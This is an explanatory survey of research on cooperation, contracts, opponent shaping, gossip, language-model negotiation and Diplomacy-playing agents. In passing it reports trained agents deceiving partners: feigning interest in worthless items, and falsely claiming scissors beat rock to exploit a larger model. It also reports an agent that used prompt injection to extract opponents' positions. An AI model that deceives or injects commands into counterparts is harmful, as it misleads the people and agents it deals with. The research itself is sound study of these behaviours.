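Contracts about single actions do not suit every situation. In the game Cleanup, agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river. Cleaning earns nothing, so self-interested learners leave the river dirty and the apples stop growing. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) argues that no agent would sign a contract that only obliged it to clean, because it would do the work for nothing in return. A designer would also have to program "clean the river" as an action by hand.

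These contracts transfer reward between agents but leave them free to act as they like. One agent proposes who will give reward to whom after which actions, and any other agent can veto the proposal. If everyone accepts, the program makes the transfers. In the game Cleanup, an agent that wants to eat can offer another agent some of its reward for each square of river the other cleans.

The researchers illustrate the effect with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which all the payoffs are losses. If both players cooperate, they get −1 each, and if both defect, they get −2 each. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Suppose a contract makes any defector pay the other player 1.5. If only one defects, both now end up with −1.5, and if both defect, the payments cancel. Each agent now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. It gets −1 instead of −1.5 if the other cooperates,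 and −1.5 instead of −2 if the other defects. Both agents also want to sign, because without the contract they would both defect and get −2 each instead of −1.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If all agents can see the full state of the game and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the highest possible total reward. The proposing agent has to leave the others no worse off than they would be without a contract, but it can keep the rest, so it gains most when the total is as large as possible.

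This also means that the proposer can take the whole gain. In the example, the two agents get a total of −2 if both cooperate, and the second agent would get −2 without a contract. The proposer can therefore add a signing fee of almost 1, which leaves it with about 0 and its partner with about −2. The researchers acknowledge that this is unfair in many settings. The proposer's advantage is stronger here than in the five firms' negotiation.

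In experiments with two, four and eight agents on complex games such as Cleanup, the training method performed nearly as well as, or better than, a single controller that chose every agent's actions. But the theorem doesn't help two allies in Gifting. The total reward there is always 1, so every outcome counts as the best possible. The third player could also veto any contract directed against it.

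Somebody must still observe what happened and transfer the payments. The contract can rely on the state of the game alone if that state shows who departed from the plan, as a dirty river might. In these experiments the payments are part of the reward, so an agent cannot break the contract. A company making such a deal would need a court or a payment platform to enforce it.

### Rewards that include others' welfare

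If nobody can enforce a contract, a developer can change its own agent's objective. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with *R* = 3, *S* = 0, *T* = 4 and *P* = 1, suppose an agent values each point its co-player earns as *w* points of its own. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*w* and defecting is worth 4. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 4*w* and defecting is worth 1 + *w*. In both cases, the agent does better by cooperating if *w* is above 1/3. Two such agents will therefore cooperate with each other, but one paired with an ordinary agent, which defects, will still cooperate every time and earn no points of its own.

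*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects with language-model agents. In its game Trust-and-Split, two agents divide ten coins in each round. Each coin is worth 10 to the agent with the better rock-paper-scissors hand and 1 to the other, but each agent sees only its own hand. The agents send each other one message, then simultaneously request a number of coins. If the requests total more than ten, the coins are divided in proportion to the requests.

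Two agents would average 50 points each if they honestly reported their hands and left the coins to whoever valued them more. If both always ask for everything, they average 27.5, which is exactly what happened when each agent was trained on its own reward. Agents trained on the sum of both rewards averaged 49.9 with each other, but only 17.5 against the greedy agents, which got 50.6.

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, ran into the same difficulty in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They considered giving one agent the sum of both payoffs, but this shifted the equilibrium to one where that agent cooperates and the other defects. They then raised only that agent's payoff for mutual cooperation. Combined with the training method described below, this led both agents to cooperate in every run. Because the agent receives the bonus only if its co-player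 also cooperates, it has a reason to insist on mutual cooperation, whereas an agent that values the total payoff gains something even by cooperating with a defector.

Summed rewards also make learning harder. As Du and colleagues point out, agents cannot tell from the group's total reward whose action earned it. In a game such as Gifting, the total never changes, so it carries no information. To avoid these problems, the designer would have to reward an agent for its ally's success but not the third player's, which means choosing the ally in advance.

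The agent's own developer has to supply the altered reward. A company has little reason to reward its agent for a rival's profit unless it can check that the rival has done the same.

### Learning that anticipates the co-player's learning

Another approach, called opponent shaping, leaves the agent's reward alone and changes how it learns. A shaping agent considers how its own behaviour will affect what its co-player learns. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the first such method, LOLA, which Stastny and colleagues later used in their fairness experiments. For two agents, it updates agent 1 as follows:

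θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ∇₁*V*¹ + δη(∇₂*V*¹)ᵀ∇₁∇₂*V*²

- θ¹ is the list of numbers that determines agent 1's policy. *V*¹ and *V*² are the total rewards that the two agents can expect, and each depends on both policies.
- ∇₁*V*¹ is the direction in which to change agent 1's policy to raise its own reward fastest, if agent 2 stays as it is. δ is the size of the step. An independent learner uses only this term.
- ∇₂*V*¹ measures how a change in agent 2's policy would affect agent 1's reward. (The raised T only arranges the numbers so that they can be multiplied.)
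- ∇₁∇₂*V*² measures how a change in agent 1's policy would alter the direction of agent 2's next learning step, and η is the assumed size of that step.

The last term therefore moves agent 1 towards behaviour that will teach agent 2 to act in ways that benefit agent 1. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose agent 1 becomes slightly more likely to cooperate after agent 2 has cooperated. Agent 2 then has more reason to learn to cooperate, which benefits agent 1. An independent learner ignores this benefit because it arrives only after the co-player has changed.

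Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Each policy had five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. Two independent learners averaged −1.98 per round. Two LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and mostly learned tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the co-player's last move.

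An agent also benefited from adopting LOLA alone. In a related test, an agent that switched to LOLA while its co-player remained an independent learner raised its average score from −1.99 to −1.28, and the co-player's rose to −1.54. When both switched, each averaged −1.04. Self-interested developers therefore have a reason to use the method, at least in this game.

The formula requires agent 1 to know the numbers inside agent 2's policy. Foerster and colleagues also tried estimating them from agent 2's moves. They used a grid game in which an agent loses two points whenever the other agent takes a coin of its colour. LOLA agents with full access to the numbers picked up their own colour about 80% of the time, and those using estimates did so about 60% of the time. Independent learners took coins regardless of colour.

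LOLA also assumes that the co-player is an independent learner, which is wrong when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt in turn. LOLA's extra term can then push the agents away from a stable outcome. According to *LOQA* (2024), later methods either try to make the two agents' assumptions consistent or blend LOLA with a more stable learning rule.

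### Shaping language models

The computation LOLA needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, so LOLA is impractical for language models with billions of them. Garcia Segura and colleagues avoid this calculation by training a model, the shaper, to learn from experience how to influence another model's learning. The shaper plays five episodes of 20 rounds against the other model, which updates after each episode. The shaper updates only after all five, to raise its total reward across them. It can therefore learn that a sacrifice in the first episode changes how its co-player behaves in the fifth. Its prompt contains the last pair of moves and a count of all earlier results. Both agents were copies of a small model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters.

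In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two independent learners both defected and got 1 each. The shaper at first cooperated just enough to keep its co-player cooperating, then slowly withdrew its own cooperation. It averaged 3.96 out of a possible 4, and its co-player averaged 0.10, even though always defecting would have guaranteed the co-player at least 1.

In the Stag Hunt, the same method helped both agents. Independent learners averaged 1.30 because most pairs chose the safe action, while a shaper and its co-player each averaged 3.96. Shaping influences the co-player, but whether this produces cooperation depends on what the shaper stands to gain. The shaper does not need access to the co-player's parameters, but the co-player must keep learning from their games.

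Piche and colleagues wanted agents that cooperate without being exploited. They first showed that ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains each agent on its own reward, led to greedy play in all three of their games across models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, this training made the models less cooperative than they had been after learning from human text.

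Their remedy adapts Advantage Alignment, a shaping method that some of the same researchers had helped to develop for small networks. An action's advantage is how much more reward it leads to than the agent could normally expect in that situation. Standard training makes an action more or less likely in proportion to the agent's own advantage at step *t*, written *A*¹ₜ. Advantage Alignment replaces this with

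*A*¹ₜ + βγ*A*²ₜ Σₖ₍ₖ﹤ₜ₎ γᵗ⁻ᵏ*A*¹ₖ.

*A*²ₜ is the co-player's advantage at the same step. The sum covers agent 1's advantages at all earlier steps *k*. The discount factor γ gives recent ones more weight, and β sets how strongly the new term counts. Suppose β is 1, γ is close to 1, and an action loses agent 1 one point but gains its co-player one. If agent 1's earlier advantages add up to 2, the result is −1 + 2 = 1, so training makes the generous action more likely. If they add up to −2, the result is −3, and training makes it less likely. Agent 1 learns to help its co-player when the game has been going well for agent 1, and to stop when it has been going badly.

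In Trust-and-Split, these agents averaged 41.6 with each other, less than the 49.9 for agents with summed rewards, but they were much harder to exploit. Against greedy agents, they scored 26.2 and their opponents scored 30.0. They also took some advantage of unconditional generosity, scoring 44.9 when paired with the agents with summed rewards, who scored 37.1.

The researchers also trained new agents to earn as much as possible against a fixed opponent. An agent trained against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that had no such training, learned to exploit it, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock. Another learned to cooperate with an Advantage Alignment agent because cooperation earned it the most.

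The method isn't reliable yet. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3, broke down. During training, though not afterwards, the method also needs the co-player's advantages, and therefore its rewards. A developer that simulates both sides has these, but competing companies probably won't share theirs. All these shaping experiments had only two players, so they do not show whether the methods could sustain an alliance against a third.

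### Reputation and gossip

Shaping and tit-for-tat work when the same agents keep meeting. In a large population, an agent may never see its partner again. Agents can then cooperate through indirect reciprocity, helping those who have helped others, but they need some way to find out what a stranger has done. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model agents can supply that information through gossip. Earlier experiments with reputation had either made everyone's record available centrally or included some agents that were altruistic from the start.

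The main test is a donation game. In each round, the program pairs agents at random and makes one agent in each pair the donor. The donor can give up *c* of its own payoff to give the recipient a larger benefit *b*. The agents then switch roles and get new partners, and no pair meets twice.

Suppose that donors help anyone who has never refused to help. A donor who follows this rule pays *c* now, receives *b* in the next round, pays again in the round after that, and so on. With discount factor γ, this is worth

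−*c* + γ*b* − γ²*c* + γ³*b* − … = (γ*b* − *c*)/(1 − γ²).

A donor who refuses avoids the cost but never receives help again, so its total payoff is 0. Cooperating is worthwhile if γ ≥ *c*/*b*. For example, if help costs the donor 1 and is worth 5 to the recipient, γ must be at least 0.2.

The argument works only if other agents hear about a refusal; otherwise, refusing has no consequences and nobody helps. The argument also fails if everyone knows which round is the last, as in the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Zhu and colleagues show that gossip can replace a complete public record if recipients report truthfully. But universal refusal is also an equilibrium, so theory alone does not predict which one the agents will reach.

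In the experiments, the recipient posted a public message in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Agents could use these messages and their own memories when deciding whether to help. The prompts told them to pursue their own long-term benefit. The table shows how often they helped in the version with no fixed end, where γ was 0.99.

| Model | Type | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
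| DeepSeek-V3.1 | chat | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o Mini | chat | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | chat | 8% | 60% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | chat | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | reasoning | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 | reasoning | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | reasoning | 0% | 69% |

Gossip made a large difference for every model. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models respond more closely to incentives, while chat models may cooperate even when they don't benefit. The evidence comes mainly from games where cooperation brings no benefit. When the game had a known end, reasoning models mostly refused to help, even with gossip, while some chat models went on helping. When gossip made cooperation worthwhile, chat models helped 87% of the time on average and reasoning models 85%.

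The results come from five runs per model and vary widely for some models. Judging by the scores, each agent had only four turns as a donor, so the endless future was mainly described in the instructions rather than played out. Agents still responded to how much that future was worth, generally helping more when γ was higher.

The wording of the gossip mattered too. When the researchers replaced messages with just a 0 or 1, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents had been told which number was good. Even when told, several models cooperated less than they did with full messages.

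Gossip can work without a court or a change to anyone's reward, but it requires a channel that everyone can read, identities that an agent cannot simply discard after a refusal, and witnesses who are willing to report. Agents in these experiments lost nothing by reporting, but a company that finds a reliable supplier might prefer not to tell its competitors.

The researchers warn that such systems could also spread defamation or exclude agents unfairly. To test this, they added two agents that never helped others but praised each other and falsely accused the rest. With most models, the honest agents compared the reports with their own experience, stopped helping the pair and earned higher average rewards than them.

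## How do agents learn to bargain in language?

Gossip can help an agent decide whom to deal with, but the two agents must still agree on terms. Researchers often study this step with a small task in which two agents divide a few items and neither knows what the items are worth to the other. The item values below come from *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017). Each agent would get 10 points if it received every item.

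| Item | Worth to agent 1 | Worth to agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| each of 3 books | 2 | 1 |
| each of 3 hats | 1 | 2 |
| 1 ball | 1 | 1 |

Suppose agent 1 takes one book, two hats and the ball, which give it 5 points, and agent 2 takes two books and one hat, which give it 4. If agent 1 swaps its two hats for agent 2's two books, agent 1 has 7 points and agent 2 has 6. Each gains 2 points because each gives up items that the other values more. Their total rises from 9 to 13, the highest possible.

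Agent 2 could instead demand everything except one book, which would give it 9 points and agent 1 2 points. The total is only 11, but the division is Pareto-optimal because any change that helped one agent would hurt the other. Suppose agent 1 would accept this demand 60% of the time. If agent 2 asked for just the hats and the ball, worth 7 points to it, agent 1 would get the three books, worth 6 points, and would accept 90% of the time. Agent 2 would then average 6.3 points, compared with 5.4 from the larger demand. An agent can therefore score more in each deal it reaches and still earn less on average, so researchers have to measure the joint total, the agent's own score and the rate of agreement separately.

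### Imitation, reward and planning in 2017

Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 written negotiations between workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and trained a neural network to predict these dialogues word by word. The resulting agent wrote fluent English but gave in too easily, and 76% of its messages in self-play were exact copies from the training data.

The researchers tried two remedies. In reward training, the agent negotiated with a fixed copy of the imitation agent, and training made it more likely to repeat its words if the dialogue ended with an above-average score. In planning, which needed no further training, the agent drafted ten possible messages, simulated the rest of the dialogue five times for each, and sent the message with the best average result. It could simulate the dialogue because it had learned to predict both sides' words.

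The table shows results against the imitation agent. Games without agreement count as 0.

| Agent | Own score | Partner's score | Agreement | Pareto-optimal deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 5.5 | 87.9% | 49.6% |
| Reward training | 7.1 | 4.2 | 89.9% | 58.6% |
| Planning | 7.3 | 5.1 | 92.9% | 63.7% |
| Both | 8.3 | 4.2 | 94.4% | 74.8% |

Reward training raised the agent's score by 1.7 points and lowered its partner's by 1.3, so most of the agent's gain came from its partner. Planning raised the agent's score by a similar amount, 1.9 points, but lowered its partner's by only 0.4, so most of the gain increased their combined score.

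The toughest agent did less well against people, who often preferred no deal to giving in. It scored an average of 8.0 in completed deals, compared with 6.2 for the imitation agent, but it reached agreement only 57% of the time. Over all games it averaged 4.6, slightly below the imitation agent's 4.7.

When Lewis and colleagues trained both agents on reward, the agents' messages also diverged from English, because the reward did not require words to keep their usual meanings. The researchers therefore kept one agent fixed and gave the other a round of imitation training after every four rounds of reward training. Even so, the agent being trained became slightly worse at predicting what people write, and its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 5.47 to 5.86.

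Some agents learned to feign interest in items that were worthless to them. In one dialogue, only the two hats were worth points to the agent. It first asked for everything except the ball, then gave up the four books as if making a concession, and ended with 10 points. Lewis and colleagues call this learned deception. The tactic works whether or not the agent represents its partner's beliefs, so the dialogue alone doesn't show that it planned to mislead.

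### When do selfish agents use a free message channel?

Agents that start without human language have to give their messages meaning themselves. *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) tested whether self-interested learners would do so. Two agents divided peppers, cherries and strawberries, and neither knew how much the other valued each item. They could be given a proposal channel, which showed each agent the division the other was offering, and a symbol channel, which carried strings of arbitrary symbols. A proposal was binding if the other agent accepted it.

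The symbols were what economists call cheap talk. According to *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), such messages are free to send, do not commit the sender to anything, and need not match what the sender does.

The researchers varied each game's length between 4 and 10 turns, so that the first agent couldn't exploit a known last turn, as a proposer could in the five firms' negotiation. They also compared selfish agents with "prosocial" ones, which were rewarded for the sum of both scores. The table gives the joint score as a fraction of the best possible total.

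| Agents | No communication | Symbols only | Symbols and proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Prosocial | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

Selfish agents gained nothing from exchanging symbols, and most of their messages consisted of one repeated symbol. When they could see each other's proposals, they learned to compromise and got roughly equal shares. Prosocial agents used the symbols to reach almost the highest possible combined reward.

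The incentives explain this. If a symbol meant "I value hats most", a selfish agent would gain by sending it even when it only slightly wanted the hats. Its partner would learn to ignore the symbol, and the agent would then have no reason to send it truthfully. A proposal is harder to abuse because the partner can accept it. Cao and colleagues suspect that selfish agents might learn to use symbols honestly if they met repeatedly and could punish misleading messages, but did not test this.

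### What language models changed

A language-model agent starts with words that already have meanings, so it can negotiate from written instructions without practising the task. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023) used such agents to study negotiations far more complicated than dividing books and hats.

In the main game, adapted from a classroom exercise, six parties discuss a project such as an airport. They must settle five issues with three to five options each, which makes 720 possible deals. Each party has secret scores for the options and a minimum total it will accept. A deal succeeds if at least five parties, including the project's proposer and its funder, reach their minimum. Only about 55 deals meet this condition. The agents speak for 24 turns, and the proposer then makes a final offer.

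Abdelnabi and colleagues found that GPT-4 succeeded in 15% to 81% of games, depending on which steps the prompt told it to follow before speaking. The best prompt told each agent to infer the others' preferences, choose a deal and plan its next move. Without the instruction to infer preferences, success fell to 60%. Telling each agent to also calculate its score for every earlier proposal lowered success from 81% to 45%, so more reasoning steps did not always help. The paper describes about 20 games per prompt, which is too few to be sure of the smaller differences.

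The researchers also told some agents to be greedy or to sabotage the talks. Agents told to compromise changed their behaviour in response and sometimes gave in to the greedy agent's demands. A saboteur could unite the others against one party.

Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, repeated the experiments with additional models. They found weaknesses in how the original study detected leaks of secret scores and compared prompts, and concluded that model rankings depend on context. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) found that models with better results on standard tests tended to do better in a buying and selling game, but the two were only loosely related.

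### A competition between prompts

One way to study the effect of wording is to hold the model constant and vary only the instructions. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) asked 253 people from more than 50 countries to write prompts for negotiating agents, all of which ran on GPT-4o-mini. Every agent negotiated with every other agent, in about 120,000 negotiations. The final tasks were the sale of a chair, where the parties only divide a fixed gain, and two negotiations with several issues, a lease and a job offer. In the lease and job negotiations, as with the books and hats, the parties could create joint gains by trading across issues.

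The researchers had another model, GPT-4.5, rate each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and sympathy, and for dominance, meaning assertiveness and self-interest. Agents with warm prompts claimed less of the value in the deals they made, but they reached more deals and so earned more points in the negotiations with several issues. Dominant agents claimed more in each deal but created less value with their partners.

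These are correlations, because the participants chose their own wording. Someone who writes a warm prompt may also give better instructions in other ways. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) proposes a more direct test, in which researchers themselves vary an agent's warmth and dominance in small steps.

The winning prompt required its agent to prepare before speaking by setting goals, judging how much each item mattered, fixing a point at which to walk away, considering the other side's priorities and comparing strategies. The agent reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for value created and the 93rd for value claimed. Another agent, Inject+Voss, claimed the most value by making its opponents reveal their positions through prompt injection, which means putting text into a message that the receiving model treats as a command. Its opponents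 rated the experience among the worst 4%, so it did not win the overall prize.

### Haggling over a price

The competition used a single small model. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) compared five larger ones in 15,000 negotiations. The models date from 2025 and stronger ones have since replaced them, but the study's design addresses several of the problems above.

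A buyer and a seller haggle over one product for up to ten rounds. The buyer has a secret maximum price, and the seller has a secret minimum. If the seller's minimum is $60 and the buyer's maximum is $100, the surplus is $40, and a price of $84 gives the seller 60% of it. In a third of the negotiations, the seller's minimum is above the buyer's maximum, so any deal would be a loss for at least one side. The agents make offers with one command and send chat messages with another, so a price mentioned in chat can't be mistaken for an offer.

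OpenAI's o3 did best in both roles. Where a gain was possible, it closed 96% of deals as a seller and took 77% of the surplus. As a buyer it closed 98% and took 47%, a high share given that sellers name the first price and usually get the larger share. As a seller it opened at about three times its limit, compared with about twice for the other models, and then made large concessions until the buyer accepted. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer. It got only 24% of the surplus and closed the fewest deals, 86%.

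Every model's prompt recommended bold opening offers and gradually smaller concessions. The tournament therefore measures how well a model applies expert advice more than whether it would have found these tactics alone.

### Training a language model with rewards

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two smaller models, versions of Qwen3 with 8 and 14 billion parameters, in the same two stages as the 2017 work. In the imitation stage, another model, DeepSeek-R1, negotiated with itself, and the Qwen models learned to reproduce its side of the dialogue turn by turn.

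In the reward stage, each Qwen model negotiated against GPT-4.1, which did not learn. The model made eight attempts at the same negotiation. A program scored each one with

*R* = 0.5 × (valid messages) + 0.5 × (working commands) + 0.5 × (consistency) + (share of the surplus),

where each term is between 0 and 1 and the last is 0 if there is no deal. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

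*A* = (*R* − average *R* of the group) / (standard deviation of *R* in the group).

Training makes the words in an attempt more likely if *A* is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose all eight attempts score the same on the first three terms. The agent gets 60% of the surplus in two attempts, 20% in two others and no deal in the remaining four. The average share is 0.2 and the standard deviation is about 0.245, so *A* is 1.63 for the 60% deals, 0 for the 20% deals and −0.82 for the attempts with no deal. A penalty for moving too far from the imitation-trained model protects the quality of the language, much as the extra imitation rounds did in 2017.

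Imitation and reward training had opposite effects. As a seller against GPT-4.1, the 14-billion-parameter model originally closed 97% of possible deals and took 39% of the surplus in them. After imitation, its share rose to 51–68%, depending on the price level, but it closed only 49% of possible deals. After reward training, it closed 99% and its share fell back to 40%.

Multiplying the two figures gives the share of all available surplus that the seller captured, which was about 38% before training, at most 34% after imitation and about 40% after reward training. Imitation therefore made the seller look like a better bargainer while lowering what it earned, and reward training recovered the loss but added little beyond it.

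The smaller model's results as a buyer are less favourable to reward training. Imitation raised its share from 22% to 41% and its deal rate from 54% to 70%, so the surplus it captured rose from about 12% to 28%. Reward training then cut its share to 20%, so even if it had closed every deal, it would have captured less surplus than after imitation alone.

Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward formula. A model scores 0 for surplus whether it rightly walks away or accepts a loss, so agreeing never lowers its surplus score. The smaller model's behaviour as a seller fits this explanation. Against o3-mini, which it had not met in training, it accepted losing deals in 4% of the negotiations where no gain was possible. Imitation cut this to 0.25%, and reward training raised it to 6.5%. The consistency term may add to the problem, because it penalises a model that rejects an offer and later takes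 a worse one, which a model can avoid by accepting early. The researchers recommend a penalty for losing deals and training against several opponents, but have not yet tested either.

### Free conversation or a fixed protocol?

All of Bergemann and colleagues' agents used formal offers, so the tournament can't show how much the format itself helped. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) tested this in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* by having two agents divide 100 units of good A and 100 of good B. In the basic version, agent 1 valued A at 2 points a unit and B at 1, and agent 2 had the opposite values. If each took the good it preferred, they would get 400 points in total, while splitting both goods equally would give them 300, or 75% of the maximum.

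Some pairs talked freely, while others had to use a fixed format for offers, acceptances and refusals. In a third version, a program also checked each message and returned any that broke the rules, such as an offer out of turn. Each cell in the table covers 30 negotiations between two copies of the same model, and the efficiency figures leave out failed negotiations.

| Model | Measure | Free conversation | Fixed format | Format with checks |
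|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | agreement | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | share of maximum total | 75% | 76% | 78% |
| Llama 4 Scout | agreement | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | share of maximum total | 76% | 84% | 83% |

Part of the measured improvement in agreement isn't real, because the program that detected agreements in free conversation missed some, for example when an agent had not written "ACCEPT" on its own line. Albayaydh and Zhao read the smaller model's three apparent failures and found that two were real agreements, so its true agreement rate is about 97%. They did not report the same check for Llama 4 Scout.

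In the basic version, if agent 1 gets *a* units of A and *b* units of B, the total is 300 + *a* − *b*. Any division with *a* equal to *b* has an efficiency of 75%, which is also the average for a division chosen at random. In free conversation, the agents therefore achieved almost none of the available joint gain. With the fixed format, Llama 4 Scout did better, reaching about the efficiency of a division in which agent 1 gets 67 units of A and 33 of B. These comparisons are approximate because some trials used other values.

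The checking program added little to the average. It made the smaller model's results more consistent, but any effect on the larger model's consistency was too small to distinguish from chance in 30 trials. The format may not have caused Llama 4 Scout's improvement, because Albayaydh and Zhao say that the freely talking agents were not prompted to look for trades across the two goods, but do not make clear whether the other agents were. The models were small and never faced a different model. In a separate task, three agents had to agree on who would do which jobs, and they succeeded once in 24 attempts.

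Albayaydh and Zhao also ran an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Under this rule, no bidder can gain by misstating what the item is worth to it. Llama 4 Scout bid its exact value of 90 every time, while Llama 3.1 did so once in 30 auctions. The researchers see this as evidence that rules that reward honesty do not guarantee honest agents. But Llama 3.1's bids ranged from 75 to 100, and the next-highest bidder valued the item at 65. If that bidder bid close to its value, Llama 3.1 lost no money by misstating its own.

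### Skill or a habit of agreeing?

Developers train chat models to give answers that people like, and both 2026 studies suggest that this could make the models poor negotiators. An agreeable agent would close many deals, so a high rate of agreement does not by itself show skill. The negotiations with no possible gain test skill better, because the right result in them is always no deal.

The five models in the tournament mostly passed. As buyers, they accepted a loss in at most 0.4% of these cases. As sellers, they did so at rates ranging from zero for o3 to 2.3% for GPT-4.1. But when the buyer was o3, a strong negotiator, GPT-4.1 accepted a loss 11.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9.5%, although both rarely did so with other buyers.

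Agreeableness can't explain o3's success either, because o3 closed the most deals and also took the largest share of the surplus. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded quickly as a buyer, but this didn't help it close deals. That is only one model in one role, though, and it closed 95% of its deals as a seller.

It is harder to rule out in the other experiments. In the competition, warm agents did well because they reached more agreements, and Vaccaro and colleagues do not separate out the deals that an agent should have refused. GPT-4 agents had an 81% success rate in the six-party talks, but their instructions told them to compromise, so the figure partly measures how well they followed instructions. What looks like generosity in a transcript can also be a mistake. GPT-3.5 proposed deals below its own minimum 19–27% of the time in those talks, which Abdelnabi and colleagues attribute to poor arithmetic.

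The Llama agents may have split everything evenly because an equal division sounded fair, or because they never noticed that a better trade existed. Albayaydh and Zhao suggest that training for agreeableness played a part, but call this an untested hypothesis. One way to test it would be to show both agents the better trade before they start. If they still split everything equally, the reason could not be that they failed to find the trade.

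## What has the game of Diplomacy shown about promises and trust?

In most of these bargaining tasks, a deal takes effect as soon as both sides accept it. In the board game Diplomacy, players make deals before every turn but are not obliged to keep them. Each of the seven players commands the armies and fleets of one European power just before the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres. A player who controls more of them can build more units, and a player who controls a majority wins the game.

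Before each turn, the players talk in private, two at a time. They write down orders for all their units, reveal them together and apply the rules, which involve no dice. All units are equally strong, so a contested advance needs support. If France orders a unit from Paris into Burgundy and Germany orders one there from Munich, neither gets in. If France's unit in Marseilles supports the move from Paris, France has two units against one and takes Burgundy. Italy can stop this by attacking Marseilles, which cuts off the support. Germany therefore needs Italy's help, but learns whether Italy has kept a promise to attack only when the players reveal their orders.

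In a two-player zero-sum game, a promise is worthless because whatever helps the speaker hurts the listener. Diplomacy's seven players also compete for a single prize, but they face the alliance dilemmas that Hughes and colleagues described. Germany and Italy both gain by stopping France, yet Italy might gain more by attacking Germany while German units are busy in the west. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) argue in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* that poker with many players is a much weaker test of how players handle these dilemmas, because its rules forbid collusion and most players fold early, leaving only two.

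### Learning to play without messages

Anthony and colleagues studied No-Press Diplomacy, a version in which players cannot talk and can cooperate only through their moves. The players' orders can combine in at least 10²¹ ways each turn, while a chess player has fewer than 100 legal moves. An earlier program, DipNet, had learned to imitate human play from about 150,000 games. It easily beat the hand-written programs before it, but reinforcement learning had failed to improve it much.

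The new method also starts by imitating people. To choose its orders, an agent then takes four steps:

- It draws a number of candidate orders from its current policy.
- It draws several guesses about what the other six players will do.
- It works out the next position for every combination of candidate and guess, and a neural network estimates the agent's prospects from there.
- It picks the candidate with the best average.

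In symbols, the estimated value of candidate *c* is

*Q*(*c*) = (1/*B*) Σₖ *v*(*T*(*s*, *c*, *b*ₖ)),

where *s* is the current position, *b*ₖ is one of *B* guesses about the other players' orders, *T* gives the next position and *v* is the network's estimate. The agents play many games this way, the researchers train a new network to imitate these improved choices, and the cycle begins again. This is best-response policy iteration.

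An agent that responds only to the latest version of an opponent can cycle through strategies without improving. In rock-paper-scissors, it moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Some versions of the method therefore respond to a mixture of all earlier policies. The resulting agents convincingly beat previous programs, although opponents trained specifically against them could still exploit them.

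### Staying close to human play

Agents that learn only from copies of themselves can develop conventions that people do not share. For example, the copies could come to treat a unit entering a neighbour's province as an offer of help, when a human neighbour would probably see an attack and hit back. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes a self-play program that was superhuman in a two-player version of the game but did poorly among several human players, because its policy did not fit what potential allies expected. More computing power would not fix this, since the program had already learned to play well with its copies.

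Their remedy is to penalise a policy for moving away from human play. Player *i* is assumed to maximise

*U*ᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = *u*ᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ *D*_KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ).

Here *u*ᵢ is the expected value of policy πᵢ when the others follow π₋ᵢ, and τᵢ is a policy that imitates people. *D*_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two policies are the same and grows as πᵢ gives more probability to actions that people rarely choose. The number λ scales the penalty.

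If the other players' policies are fixed, the best policy gives each action *a* a probability proportional to τᵢ(*a*) × *e*^(*Q*(*a*)/λ), where *Q*(*a*) is the action's expected value. Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10%, but A is worth 0.5 and B 0.6. With λ at 1, the agent chooses B 11% of the time, close to the human rate. With λ at 0.1, it chooses B 23% of the time, and with λ at 0.01 it nearly always chooses B. A move that people never make still has a probability of zero, however good it is.

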